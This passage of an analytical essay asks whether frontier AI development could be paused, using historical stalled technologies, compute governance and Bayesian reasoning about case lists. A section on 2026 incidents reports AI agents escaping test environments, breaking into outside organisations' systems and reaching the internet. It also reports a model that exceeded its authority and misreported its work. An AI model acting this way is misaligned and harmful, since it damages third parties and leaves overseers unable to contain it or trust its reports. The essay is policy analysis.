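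Few restrictions have had no outside adopter. The 1974 pause on certain recombinant DNA experiments came close, but it was brief. Korzekwa suggests that scientists might prevent outside adoption more easily than governments because scientific communities cross borders and may have more influence over what happens globally, whereas social norms are mostly local. The taboo on geoengineering worked this way while climate scientists were the main people interested in the subject, but it did not keep the geoengineering company Stardust from finding investors.

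## How frontier AI differs from the listed cases in value and spread

Even if researchers overcame all these problems and measured the true rate at which technologies stall, that rate would apply to frontier AI only if AI resembled the technologies studied in the features that affect how likely a stall is.

For example, an unbiased survey of 100 technologies might find that 25 stalled. For 80 of the 100, the actors who decided whether to proceed had little to gain, and 24 (30 per cent) stalled. For the other 20, those actors could have kept large profits, and one (5 per cent) stalled. For a technology of high private value, 5 per cent is therefore a better estimate of the chance of stalling than the overall rate of 25 per cent.

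Researchers can make this correction only if the survey includes enough profitable technologies that are easy to copy. If two of the 20 profitable technologies were as easy to copy as software, and neither stalled, the true stall rate for such technologies could still be as high as 78 per cent, using a 95 per cent confidence limit. If none was that easy to copy, the survey would contain no direct evidence about such technologies, and adding more reactors or vaccines wouldn't help.

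Every technology is unique in some way, so a difference is grounds for dismissing a comparison only if there is reason to think it affects the chance of a stall. For AI, the obvious candidates are private value and ease of copying, and timing may be another. Governments restricted CFCs and nuclear power after years of use, but people who fear that an advanced AI system could do irreversible harm want restrictions in place before anyone builds it. Geoengineering is the closest case, because opponents helped stop some experiments before they took place.

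### What developers can earn

Korzekwa compared the hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars at stake in his three cases with annual funding for AI, which he put at around $100 billion in 2023. By that comparison, people had already passed up technologies worth more than AI.

Spending on AI has since grown sharply. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, much of it on data centres. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. The $725 billion is about seven times Korzekwa's figure, though it leaves out other investors and includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

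Korzekwa also compared unlike quantities. The trillions were benefits to the whole world, while the $100 billion was what investors were willing to pay. Investment is better evidence of private value. By that measure, geoengineering is worth far less than AI, since Stardust's $75 million is about one ten-thousandth of what the four technology companies planned to spend in a year.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 when it applied to list its shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* (2026) gives these figures:

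| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $551 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | $2,980 million |
| 2025 | $4,585 million | $8,060 million |
| First half of 2026 | $16,286 million | $693 million |

According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about 8 cents per dollar of revenue. Its net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge caused by a rise in the company's valuation.

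Investors expect much larger profits later. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reported that some of them valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation in November. Korzekwa had expected companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and so far he seems right. Among the listed technologies, only fossil fuels clearly offered companies gains on this scale, and they are still widely used.

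A developer that stopped training stronger models would keep some of this revenue, because it could still sell the models it has. The private value of the next model is the difference between the company's profits with it and without it. That difference depends heavily on what rivals do.

An AI company that paused alone would soon be selling something that its rivals offered for a fraction of the price. Artificial Analysis combines several tests of AI models into one index. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that OpenAI's mid-range model GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, matched the index score of GPT-6 Astra, the company's best model in September. Sol cost $1.01 per task, compared with $6.24 for Astra, a drop of 84 per cent in about two and a half months. If all the companies paused, each could keep selling its existing models and save the cost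 of training new ones. As with the missile treaties, a single company can have a much stronger incentive to continue than the industry as a whole.

Long contracts add to the pressure. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, attaches a "$441 billion asterisk" to Anthropic's success because of its commitments, while Kahawatungu adds up its named computing contracts to roughly $637 billion. On either total, Anthropic needs much more revenue to pay for them. But such commitments don't guarantee that work will continue, as the cancelled American reactors show. Khaleej Times describes a worldwide sell-off of technology shares by investors who doubt that AI spending will pay off. If investment fell just after a government restricted AI, people compiling cases of stalled technologies could easily attribute the slump to the restriction, even if it had already begun.

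### Copyable models and falling costs

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights and suitable chips can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, and in May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that these open-weight models lagged the frontier by four months.

Peter Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier development. He is not the Barnett who co-wrote the Mechanize essay.

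Reactors and aircraft spread less easily than trained models, because someone who steals the plans still has to build the machine. Published laboratory methods, such as the 1970s techniques for joining DNA, spread more like models do, although scientists needed skill and materials to use them. Giving up a trained model is also harder to verify than giving up missiles, because developers make many copies of its weights during training and nobody has a reliable way to prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

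Training also becomes cheaper as researchers find more efficient methods. Suppose a leading developer pauses and a rival has a share *s* of its computing power. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *a* each year, the rival can match the leader after

ln(1 / *s*) / ln(*a*) years.

Peter Barnett cites estimates of *a* from 3 to 60, which give very different results.

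| Yearly gain in efficiency | Rival with 10% of the leader's computing power | Rival with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 50 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months |

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, makes the same calculation with a rate close to the slowest one. He notes that progress would probably slow during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but that AI systems capable of doing research could speed it up.

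Open-weight models lag the leaders by four months, but their developers could take longer than that to catch up if the leaders stopped. Followers learn partly from the leaders' advances, and they have less to learn from as they draw level. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a country that is six months behind and initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's advances. In the model, it takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, or 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. A pause by the leaders alone could therefore slow other developers too, but much less if they have plenty of chips.

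### Concentrated chips and visible data centres

Frontier training is still easier to see than many activities on the lists. Peter Barnett notes that a few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, using equipment and memory from a handful of suppliers. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and few researchers can advance the frontier. By contrast, biologists in 1974 could join DNA in ordinary laboratories, and the Soviet Union hid a large biological weapons programme.

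Korzekwa says that people soon notice when someone starts building a nuclear power plant, but that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Inspectors would need tools that can distinguish training from ordinary use, and Peter Barnett says these have to advance beyond prototypes. As a last resort, governments could switch off their chips and let rivals check, but they would then also lose the income from existing models.

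The comparison with past cases therefore depends on which part of AI people want to restrict.

| Technology | Gain the developer could keep | Ease of copying | Visibility of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Moderate | Low | High |
| Geoengineering with sulphates | Low | High | High once deployed |
| CFCs | Moderate | Moderate | High, through traces in the air |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Low | High | Low |
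| Training frontier AI | High | Low, but rising | High for data centres, low for research |
| Running a trained AI model | High | Very high once the weights are public | Low |

These ratings are rough, but no earlier technology in the table combines high private value with easy copying. We may learn something from the record of nuclear power about restricting large training runs, at least while they need large sites, but we can learn very little from it about preventing people from running a model they have already downloaded.

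### How long restraint would remain feasible

Peter Barnett considers an international agreement that would ban training AI above a set amount of computing power, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict some research. He identifies 15 developments that could undermine it. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including more efficient training methods and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. He rates six as difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to places where governments can't find them, and four as reversible. He gives no date for when an agreement would become unworkable, and doubts that anyone could recognise that point in advance. He concludes that governments should act early. That may be good advice, but his argument can't show how much time is left.

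Gan calculates when an agreement between two rival countries to pause would stop being worthwhile for them. Each can secretly resume, so the other must have time to respond before the cheater catches up or gains a decisive lead. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project would need less and less time. In his example, the follower could catch up in 12 months at the start but in 5.74 months after two years. As this time shrinks, the countries have to monitor each other more closely. After 18.9 months, it falls below 6.89 months, and the countries would lose more from the necessary monitoring than they gain from the agreement.

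The pause could hold for 25.5 months if both countries also did a verified amount of safety research, and for 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would have no reason to start the pause. Gan was testing a proposed agreement with a five-year pause, longer than any of these.

The figures are much less certain than they look. Gan calls the calibration illustrative. It assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and several inputs come from another group's scenario rather than from data. The mechanism is more credible than the dates, and it suggests that an agreement limiting new chips as well as training should last longer, because the accumulation of chips makes cheating faster.

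Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion without a formal model. He thinks a large coalition could use control over chips to prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades, because governments would struggle to detect research on better algorithms. He is more optimistic about rules within one country.

One of his reasons has no parallel in the recombinant DNA case, where biologists could settle their safety rules in front of journalists in 1975. A national regulator can examine a company's secret methods and approve the next model without telling competitors. An international body might employ inspectors from a rival country, who could pass on the methods. Agreeing on when to restart could therefore be harder than agreeing to stop.

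Both estimates are long enough for the delay of a couple of years that Grace hoped for. They do not support lasting abandonment.

### The pauses of 2026

AI now has its own cases of paused work. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had since paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety. Anthropic paused some of its work the same summer, after disclosing that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. OpenAI stopped training again in September and cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model.

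| Case | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | A model escaped its isolated test environment | Some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models, and its largest planned run | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| Anthropic, summer | Apparently the breaches during tests | Higher-risk training environments and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks | Anthropic continued to release models |
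| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authority and misreported its work | The planned October release | Permanent for this version | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

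All four are dramatic enough for future compilers to remember, unlike any training runs that developers may have quietly postponed.

These pauses were also very brief compared with the seven-month pause on recombinant DNA experiments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on the September pause only after OpenAI announced on 23 October that the pause had ended. A compiler who relied on the company's statements in mid-October could have recorded it as still in progress. The dates come from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found weaknesses in the company's internal systems during an earlier review but had not verified its repairs.

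During the September pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said the agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI then repaired the flaws and restricted its networks. Its other business continued, and it launched two other new models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the same period (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*).

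The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra was partial too. OpenAI may use the underlying model for further training, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026). Customers waited roughly two to seven weeks longer than planned for a new Astra model. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) says the replacement was the company's first public model with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development. Listing GPT-6.1 Astra as an abandoned technology would treat one version of a product as the whole line.

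OpenAI's rivals kept advancing the frontier during its pauses. By the time GPT-6.2 Astra appeared, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it on the Artificial Analysis index. There is no evidence that either company sped up because OpenAI had paused, so this is not leakage. The August and September pauses lasted 25 days combined. If OpenAI does a third of the world's frontier work, which is only a guess, stopping all of it for that long would delay the frontier by about eight days. The true delay was probably shorter, because the August pause covered only part of the company's training.

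It is also unclear to what extent these were acts of restraint. OpenAI gave up training time and a product launch while competing closely with Anthropic, so it had an incentive to continue. But the companies may mainly have been protecting themselves, since customers are unlikely to want a model that exceeds its authority and misreports what it did, and breaking into other companies' systems could expose a developer to lawsuits. The cases show that leading developers will interrupt valuable work for days or weeks after an incident, but not that any developer would stop for long enough to lose its position.

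### Stronger incentives or stronger motives

Many of these differences suggest that AI will be harder to restrain than the listed technologies. The companies that decide whether to develop AI can keep large gains from it, and their customers increasingly depend on them. Kahawatungu reports that the number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026. Korzekwa adds that the taboo on geoengineering worked while the field was small, whereas many people have already invested their careers in AI. The standard for success may also be higher. Someone worried about nuclear waste will probably think that halving the number of reactors roughly halves the problem, but a single AI system might endanger the whole world, so restrictions as effective as those on nuclear power could still fail.

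The dangers of AI could also create stronger motives for restraint than past technologies did. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower development of advanced models, and the company's share prospectus warns of "catastrophic existential risks to humanity". Such a catastrophe would also kill the decision-makers. AI Impacts' list leaves out technologies that people gave up to protect themselves. If governments would stop out of fear for their own survival, the list is a poor guide to how they would behave.

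Carlsmith illustrates this motive with two countries that could each race to build a superintelligent AI. One country believes the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if it builds the system first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If it expects its rival to race, it has good reason to race too. If it expects its rival to hold back, racing would raise the risk from 10 to 50 per cent, so it may prefer to hold back as well. In an ordinary arms race, by contrast, a country gains by building more weapons whatever its rival does. Carlsmith's argument only works if leaders believe something like these numbers, and he accepts that some may not take the risk seriously.

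The evidence from 2026 only weakly supports the second view. The incidents prompted two leading developers to pause, but both treated them mainly as security failures they could fix. A more serious AI accident might turn much of the public against the technology, as Chernobyl did with nuclear power, and governments could then impose restrictions that no developer would choose for itself.

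## How much a case list should change a forecast about AI

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that governments or developers could hold back frontier AI for at least ten years, and then finds AI Impacts' list of fourteen cases. How much the reader should raise that estimate depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable such a list is if a slowdown of that length is feasible than if it is not.

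Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

A probability of 20 per cent corresponds to odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

### Fourteen cases or one search

The simplest method treats the fourteen technologies as independent pieces of evidence. If each is 1.3 times as probable when the claim is true as when it is false, the combined likelihood ratio is 1.3¹⁴, or about 39. The odds that the claim is true rise from 0.25 to 9.8, and the probability rises from 20 to 91 per cent.

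AI Impacts searched all of history for stalled technologies and found fourteen. This is weaker evidence than picking fourteen technologies at random and finding that all of them had stalled. History contains thousands of technologies, so such a search would probably succeed even if nobody could slow AI. If the probability of finding a list like this is 0.95 if people can slow AI and 0.85 if they can't, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.85 = 1.12, and the estimated probability that they can rises from 20 to 22 per cent.

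A small model with illustrative inputs shows how the two probabilities could be so close. Suppose the search would find 36 cases on average if the claim is true and 18 if it is false, and that the number found follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. The probability of finding at least fourteen is then more than 99.9 per cent if the claim is true and 86 per cent if it is false. The ratio of these probabilities is only 1.17, even though stalls are twice as common if the claim is true.

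In the model, the effect of the list also depends on when the compilers stopped searching. AI Impacts calls its uninvestigated cases a non-exhaustive list, so "at least fourteen" is the right description. If the staff had searched as thoroughly as they could and found only fourteen, the result would fit an average of 18 much better than an average of 36, and the list would be evidence against the claim.

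The result depends mostly on how easily someone could compile the list if the claim were false. In the table, the probability that someone could compile it if the claim were true stays at 0.95.

| Chance of finding such a list if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | A 20% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.85 | 1.12 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 32% |
| 0.2 | 4.75 | 54% |

Raising the 0.95 to 1 adds less than one percentage point to the 22 per cent. The starting estimate matters more. A reader who begins at 50 per cent ends at 53, and one who begins at 5 per cent ends just below 6. In the simple method, the result depends heavily on the ratio for each case, because the calculation raises it to the fourteenth power. A ratio of 1.1 gives 49 per cent and a ratio of 1.5 gives 99, and it would be hard to defend choosing either over the other for a technology that nobody has investigated.

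A sceptic's list of failed restrictions needs the same treatment. Suppose someone would find such a list with probability 0.95 if a lasting slowdown is impossible and 0.85 if it is feasible. The list then lowers the estimated probability that a slowdown is feasible from 20 to 18 per cent. A reader who sees both lists returns to 20 per cent.

### One close case

A single case can be stronger evidence than the whole list. Suppose a researcher picks a technology that closely resembles frontier AI, without knowing how it turned out, and then checks its history. Suppose also that restraint would have lasted in 60 per cent of such cases if the claim is true and in 20 per cent if it is false. Finding that restraint lasted then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 and raises the estimate from 20 to 43 per cent. Finding that it did not last has a ratio of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 and lowers the estimate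 from 20 to 11 per cent.

The case loses most of this value if the researcher went looking for a success. Suppose there are ten equally close technologies, and the researcher reports one that was successfully restrained. The chance that at least one of the ten was restrained is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89 per cent if the claim is false, and almost 100 per cent if it is true. The ratio drops from 3 to 1.12, which is no better than the list's. Careful research into the reported case can't restore the ratio, because it doesn't show what happened to the other nine.

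### Cases that share causes

Even fourteen technologies chosen at random would not be fourteen independent tests if the same events affected several of them. AI Impacts dates the restriction on vaccine challenge trials to the National Research Act of 1974, the American law that created institutional review boards. Another entry on the list is studies prevented by the burden of complying with those boards or with European privacy law. Nuclear power, nuclear weapons and the use of nuclear explosions in construction all raised fears of radiation, and many of the same environmental groups opposed nuclear power, fracking and genetically modified crops.

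The *effective number of cases* is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information. To derive it, treat each case as a noisy measurement of how easily societies can hold back a technology. Let each measurement have variance σ², and let every pair have the same correlation, ρ. The average of *n* such measurements has variance

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*.

The average of *m* independent measurements has variance σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives

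*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

With fourteen cases and a correlation of 0.3, *m* is 14 / 4.9, or about 3. A ratio of 1.3 for each effective case gives a combined ratio of about 2.1, which raises the estimate from 20 to 35 per cent instead of 91. Multiplying the ratios is only an approximation, but it shows the size of the correction.

Adding more cases of the same kind hardly helps. *m* can't exceed 1 / ρ, which is 3.3 in this example, however large *n* becomes. If Maas's 160 candidates had the same correlation, they would count as 3.3 independent cases, compared with 2.9 for the fourteen.

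Nobody has measured the correlation. At 0.1 the fourteen cases would count as about six independent ones, and at 0.5 as about two. The formula also assumes that every pair of cases is equally correlated, but the three nuclear entries probably have more in common with each other than with dietary restrictions, also on the list. It corrects only for shared causes and not for how the cases were selected, so the 35 per cent is still too high if a compiler could have found such a list anyway.

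### Weighting cases by their likeness to AI

Some technologies tell us more about AI than others do, so a researcher may want to give them more weight. If *xᵢ* is 1 when technology *i* stalled and 0 when it went ahead, and *sᵢ* is its similarity to AI, the weighted stall rate is

(*s₁x₁* + *s₂x₂* + … + *sₙxₙ*) / (*s₁* + *s₂* + … + *sₙ*).

*On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, 2009) proposes defining objective probabilities as weighted frequencies of this kind.

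In the imagined survey of 100 technologies, 24 of the 80 with low private value stalled, but only one of the 20 with high private value did. If each low-value technology has a weight of 0.1 and each high-value one a weight of 1, the weighted stall rate is (2.4 + 1) / (8 + 20), or about 12 per cent. That lies between the unweighted rate of 25 per cent and the 5 per cent for high-value technologies alone.

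Weighting makes the estimate more relevant to AI but also more subject to chance. The effective number of cases is now the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which is 28² / 20.8, or about 38. Chance therefore affects the estimate about as much as it would affect a survey of 38 technologies.

Similarity weights can't correct the bias in a list that contains only stalls, because the weighted stall rate is 100 per cent whatever the weights. The weights are useful only once the researcher adds technologies that went ahead.

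A case can also be unlike AI overall and still offer a lesson that applies to it. Korzekwa expects some lessons to transfer because they reflect general principles. One possible example is that regulators, like the review boards for vaccine trials, get more blame for mistakes than credit for successes. He sees no particular reason for this to work differently with AI, though he is unsure whether AI regulators would face such incentives. Vaccine trials could therefore deserve a lot of weight in forecasting how an AI regulator would behave, but little in forecasting whether governments will create one with the power to stop a training run.

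### The reference class problem

Frontier AI belongs to many classes. It is software, a potential weapon, a product of a few large companies, and a technology whose developers have warned about it. Each class has its own stall rate, and the data don't determine which rate applies to AI. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek separated the reference class problem into two problems. The metaphysical problem is that a single event seems to have several different probabilities. Hájek thinks this disappears if every probability is a probability *given* some condition. For example, the chance of a stall given that a technology is software can differ from the chance given that it is a potential weapon, and both can be correct. The epistemological problem is which of these probabilities someone should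 use to form beliefs and make decisions, and Hájek concedes that this problem remains.

Hans Reichenbach, who named the reference class problem, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For AI, the narrow classes are nearly empty. Governments may have tried to restrict only one or two very profitable technologies that anyone can copy, while the class of all technologies contains thousands of cases that have little to do with AI. Weighting cases by similarity is a compromise that lets distant cases count a little instead of fully or not at all. But setting the weights still requires deciding which similarities matter, just as choosing a class does.

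A forecaster who can't choose between several reasonable classes should report the results for each. If the stall rate is 5 per cent in one class and 25 per cent in another, reporting only the average of 15 per cent would hide part of the uncertainty.

### Bounds when the missing cases are unknown

A researcher who can't estimate how the missing cases ended can still calculate the lowest and highest rates that the known cases allow.

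Suppose historians have a register of 1,000 comparable technologies and know what happened to 600 of them. Thirty of the 600, or 5 per cent, were cases of restraint. The overall rate is 3 per cent if none of the other 400 were cases of restraint, and 43 per cent if all of them were. Without further assumptions, it could be anywhere in that range.

Assumptions narrow the range, and stating them lets readers judge whether they accept the result. Someone who agrees with Maas that forgotten technologies include at least as much restraint as remembered ones would expect at least 20 cases among the 400, which raises the lower bound to 5 per cent. Someone who also thinks restraint is at most twice as common among the forgotten technologies as among the remembered ones would expect no more than 40, which lowers the upper bound to 7 per cent. Nearly all the precision in "5 to 7 per cent" comes from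 these two assumptions.

The same method works for the likelihood ratio. A reader may be able to say only that the chance of finding the list is between 0.95 and 1 if a lasting slowdown is feasible, and between 0.5 and 0.95 if it is not. The ratio then lies between 1 and 2, so the list moves a 20 per cent estimate to between 20 and 33 per cent. That range is wide, but it excludes the 91 per cent that the simple method gives.

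### What experiments show about forecasting from analogies

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested whether analogies improve forecasts by asking experts to predict decisions in eight conflicts. Experts using unaided judgement were right 32 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for forecasts from a structured use of analogies. Random guessing would have scored 28 per cent.

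Their 2004 working paper describes the method. The conflicts were real, and included a hostile takeover bid, a nurses' pay dispute and a dispute between two countries over a dam. Green and Armstrong disguised them when necessary and offered three to six possible outcomes for each. The experts described as many similar situations as they could, listed similarities and differences, rated each situation's similarity to the conflict from 0 to 10, and matched its outcome to one of the options. Green and Armstrong then applied a fixed rule that took the outcome of the highest-rated analogy as the forecast.

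The rule was more accurate than the experts' own judgement. When the experts made their own forecasts after completing the exercise, they were right 42 per cent of the time. In 22 cases they contradicted their own analogies, and 25 per cent of those forecasts were accurate, compared with 45 per cent of the rule's forecasts from the same analogies.

Forecasts were right 56 per cent of the time when an expert had thought of two or more analogies, and 38 per cent when the expert had thought of only one. Experts who had thought of two or more and also had direct experience of the closest one were right 60 per cent of the time, but that figure comes from just 23 forecasts. Experts who can think of several similar disputes may understand such disputes better, so these results don't show that a longer list makes a better forecast. When Green and Armstrong used all the analogies, by counting them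 or weighting them by similarity, accuracy was 39 to 40 per cent, lower than with the closest analogy alone.

The experiment covered only eight conflicts, and structured analogies did worse than unaided judgement in one of them, the nurses' dispute. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random. If experts tried the structured method but could think of no analogy, they counted them as unaided, although this slightly favoured unaided judgement. The forecasts were about disputes with a short list of possible endings, not about what governments will do over decades.

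A later test found a smaller benefit from analogies. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) asked 55 experts to predict the results of two government programmes in a European Union country, a laptop subsidy for students and internet-safety training for parents. Analogies improved accuracy by 8.4 per cent over unaided judgement. In this version the experts made the final forecasts themselves and thought of about one analogy each on average. Five other experts, who met to compare analogies and agree on a forecast, did 54.4 per cent better than unaided judgement, but one group of five is too little evidence for a general conclusion.

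These studies give some support to the idea that one close case is more useful than a long list. However, the experts looked for cases similar to the one they were forecasting, while people who compile lists of stalled technologies choose cases by how they ended. An expert who could name only disputes that the workers won would always predict a win for the workers.

Green and Armstrong also describe the risk of relying on a single analogy. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, its officials compared the site only with Milford Haven in Wales, which they considered the most similar. Critics pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated for long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later, the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

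### A procedure for coding the cases

Collier and Mahoney consider the frame of comparison crucial to judging selection bias, so a researcher should choose it before collecting cases. In the remaining steps, the researcher records what each case can show about AI.

1. Write down the inclusion rule, and apply it to technologies that stalled and to those that went ahead. One possible rule would cover every technology that a company or government was paying to develop when a national legislature, regulator or scientific academy formally considered restricting it between 1950 and 2000.
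2. Estimate the private value to whoever made the decision.
3. Record whether investment, sales or research was rising or falling in the years before the restriction.
4. Estimate the effect on the world as a whole, after subtracting work that moved elsewhere or continued in secret.
5. Record when the restriction began and ended, and mark it as unfinished if it still applies.
6. Rate the technology's likeness to AI on features chosen in advance, such as the gain a developer could keep, the ease of copying and the visibility of the work.

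Two people should code each case separately and report where they disagree. They can complete the second and third steps using only documents from before the restriction, so that knowing the outcome doesn't influence their estimates.

The table applies steps 2 to 6 to six of AI Impacts' fourteen cases. A question mark means the evidence is thin or disputed.

| Case | Private value | Earlier trend | Worldwide effect | Duration | Likeness to AI |
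|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Low until recently (?) | Little activity | Less research (?), effect on use unknown (?) | 1974 to 2006 for research (?), unfinished for use | Low in value, high in ease of copying |
| Nuclear power in the United States | Moderate (?) | Orders growing before 1974 and falling before 1979 | Partial, since other countries kept building | About 30 years with almost no construction starts | High in visibility, low in ease of copying |
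| Vaccine challenge trials | Low for review boards, unclear for companies (?) | Unknown (?) | COVID-19 vaccines perhaps two months later (?) | Since 1974, with at least 60 trials by 2018 | Low |
| CFCs | Moderate, lower once substitutes existed | Growing (?) | Large, since production almost ended | Since 1987, unfinished | Low, because of the substitutes |
| Airships | Low by 1937 | Falling | Close to none | No clear restriction | Low |
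| Heritable genome editing in humans | Low to moderate (?) | No practical method before 2012 | Unknown (?) | Since the 2010s, unfinished | Moderate, because restrictions came before wide use |

These six cases fail the first step, because AI Impacts chose all of them as technologies that people did not pursue. Giving each row a likelihood ratio and multiplying the ratios would therefore be wrong. The table is useful for deciding which cases deserve further work, and which technologies that people did pursue would make a fair comparison.

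Coding can also reveal problems with an entry. AI Impacts gives two possible start dates for geoengineering. One of them, 2006, is the year research took off, so for research it is closer to the end of the stall than the beginning. For nuclear power, AI Impacts puts the value resisted at $1–10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. A utility could keep some of the money but hardly any of the benefit from the lives saved, so the two figures belong in separate columns.

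Of the six cases, only the restriction of CFCs clearly had a large worldwide effect, and manufacturers could replace CFCs. American nuclear power most resembles the training of frontier models, but the restriction affected only part of the world and demand was already weakening. None of the six would justify a ratio near 3 for the claim that a lasting AI slowdown is feasible. To justify that ratio, a case would need to show that a restriction stopped a growing technology worldwide for a decade, when the technology was very profitable for the companies developing it and had no good substitute.

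### Choosing weights to suit the conclusion

A critic could object that all this gives researchers more ways to get the answer they want. In the survey of 100 technologies, a researcher could report any rate from 5 to 25 per cent just by changing the weight of the low-value ones. A researcher could also dismiss the nuclear power case by stressing that AI models are easy to copy, or keep it by stressing that data centres are easy to see.

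A simple count doesn't solve this, because it gives airships and CFCs equal weight, which is itself a poor choice of weights. Researchers can limit the problem by publishing their weights before they code the outcomes, much as Green and Armstrong specified their rule before they tested the alternatives. They can also ask people who disagree with them to propose weights, and report the results under both sets. If the stall rate is below 10 per cent under both, the choice between them matters little.

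Gilboa and colleagues propose a more ambitious solution: estimating the similarity function from the data. A researcher could hide the outcome of one technology, predict it from the others using a trial set of weights, and repeat this for every technology. The best weights give the smallest total error. If private value predicts which technologies stall and the decade of invention does not, private value will get a large weight and the decade almost none, whatever the researcher prefers.

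Estimating how much weight each factor should have requires many cases, including both technologies that stalled and technologies that didn't. If every case is a stall, every set of weights predicts the outcomes perfectly, so the data can't show which set is best. Even good estimates would describe only what mattered for past technologies. If the danger of human extinction creates a motive for restraint that was absent for earlier technologies, past data contain no information about how much weight that motive should have.

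### Whether discounting leaves only intuition

Another objection is that a determined critic can find a fault in every precedent, and someone who discards them all must rely on intuition. The experiments partly support this objection, since unaided experts did little better than chance. A forecaster who ignored history completely would probably do worse than one who used it imperfectly.

An example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, which Green and Armstrong retell, shows what would be lost. Kahneman's small team, working on a new curriculum for Israeli schools, predicted that it would need 18 to 30 months to prepare a proposal. He then asked a member with long experience of such work to think of similar projects. The man recalled that about 40 per cent of the teams had given up and that the others had all taken at least seven years, and Kahneman's project went on to take eight years.

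The precedents Kahneman heard about were useful because they included both the teams that finished and the teams that gave up. If he had heard only about the failures, he would have learned just that teams sometimes fail, which he presumably already knew. A forecaster can therefore discount a list of cases chosen because they failed and still take history seriously. A survey of cases chosen without regard to outcome could change a forecast a lot in either direction.

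A discounted case should still change the forecast a little, since a ratio of 1.12 is above 1. Several independent pieces of evidence with modest ratios can also add up. Three with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise an estimate from 20 to 46 per cent. Some of this evidence can concern AI directly, such as whether inspectors can tell a training run from ordinary use, or whether rival developers keep to a pause they have agreed on.

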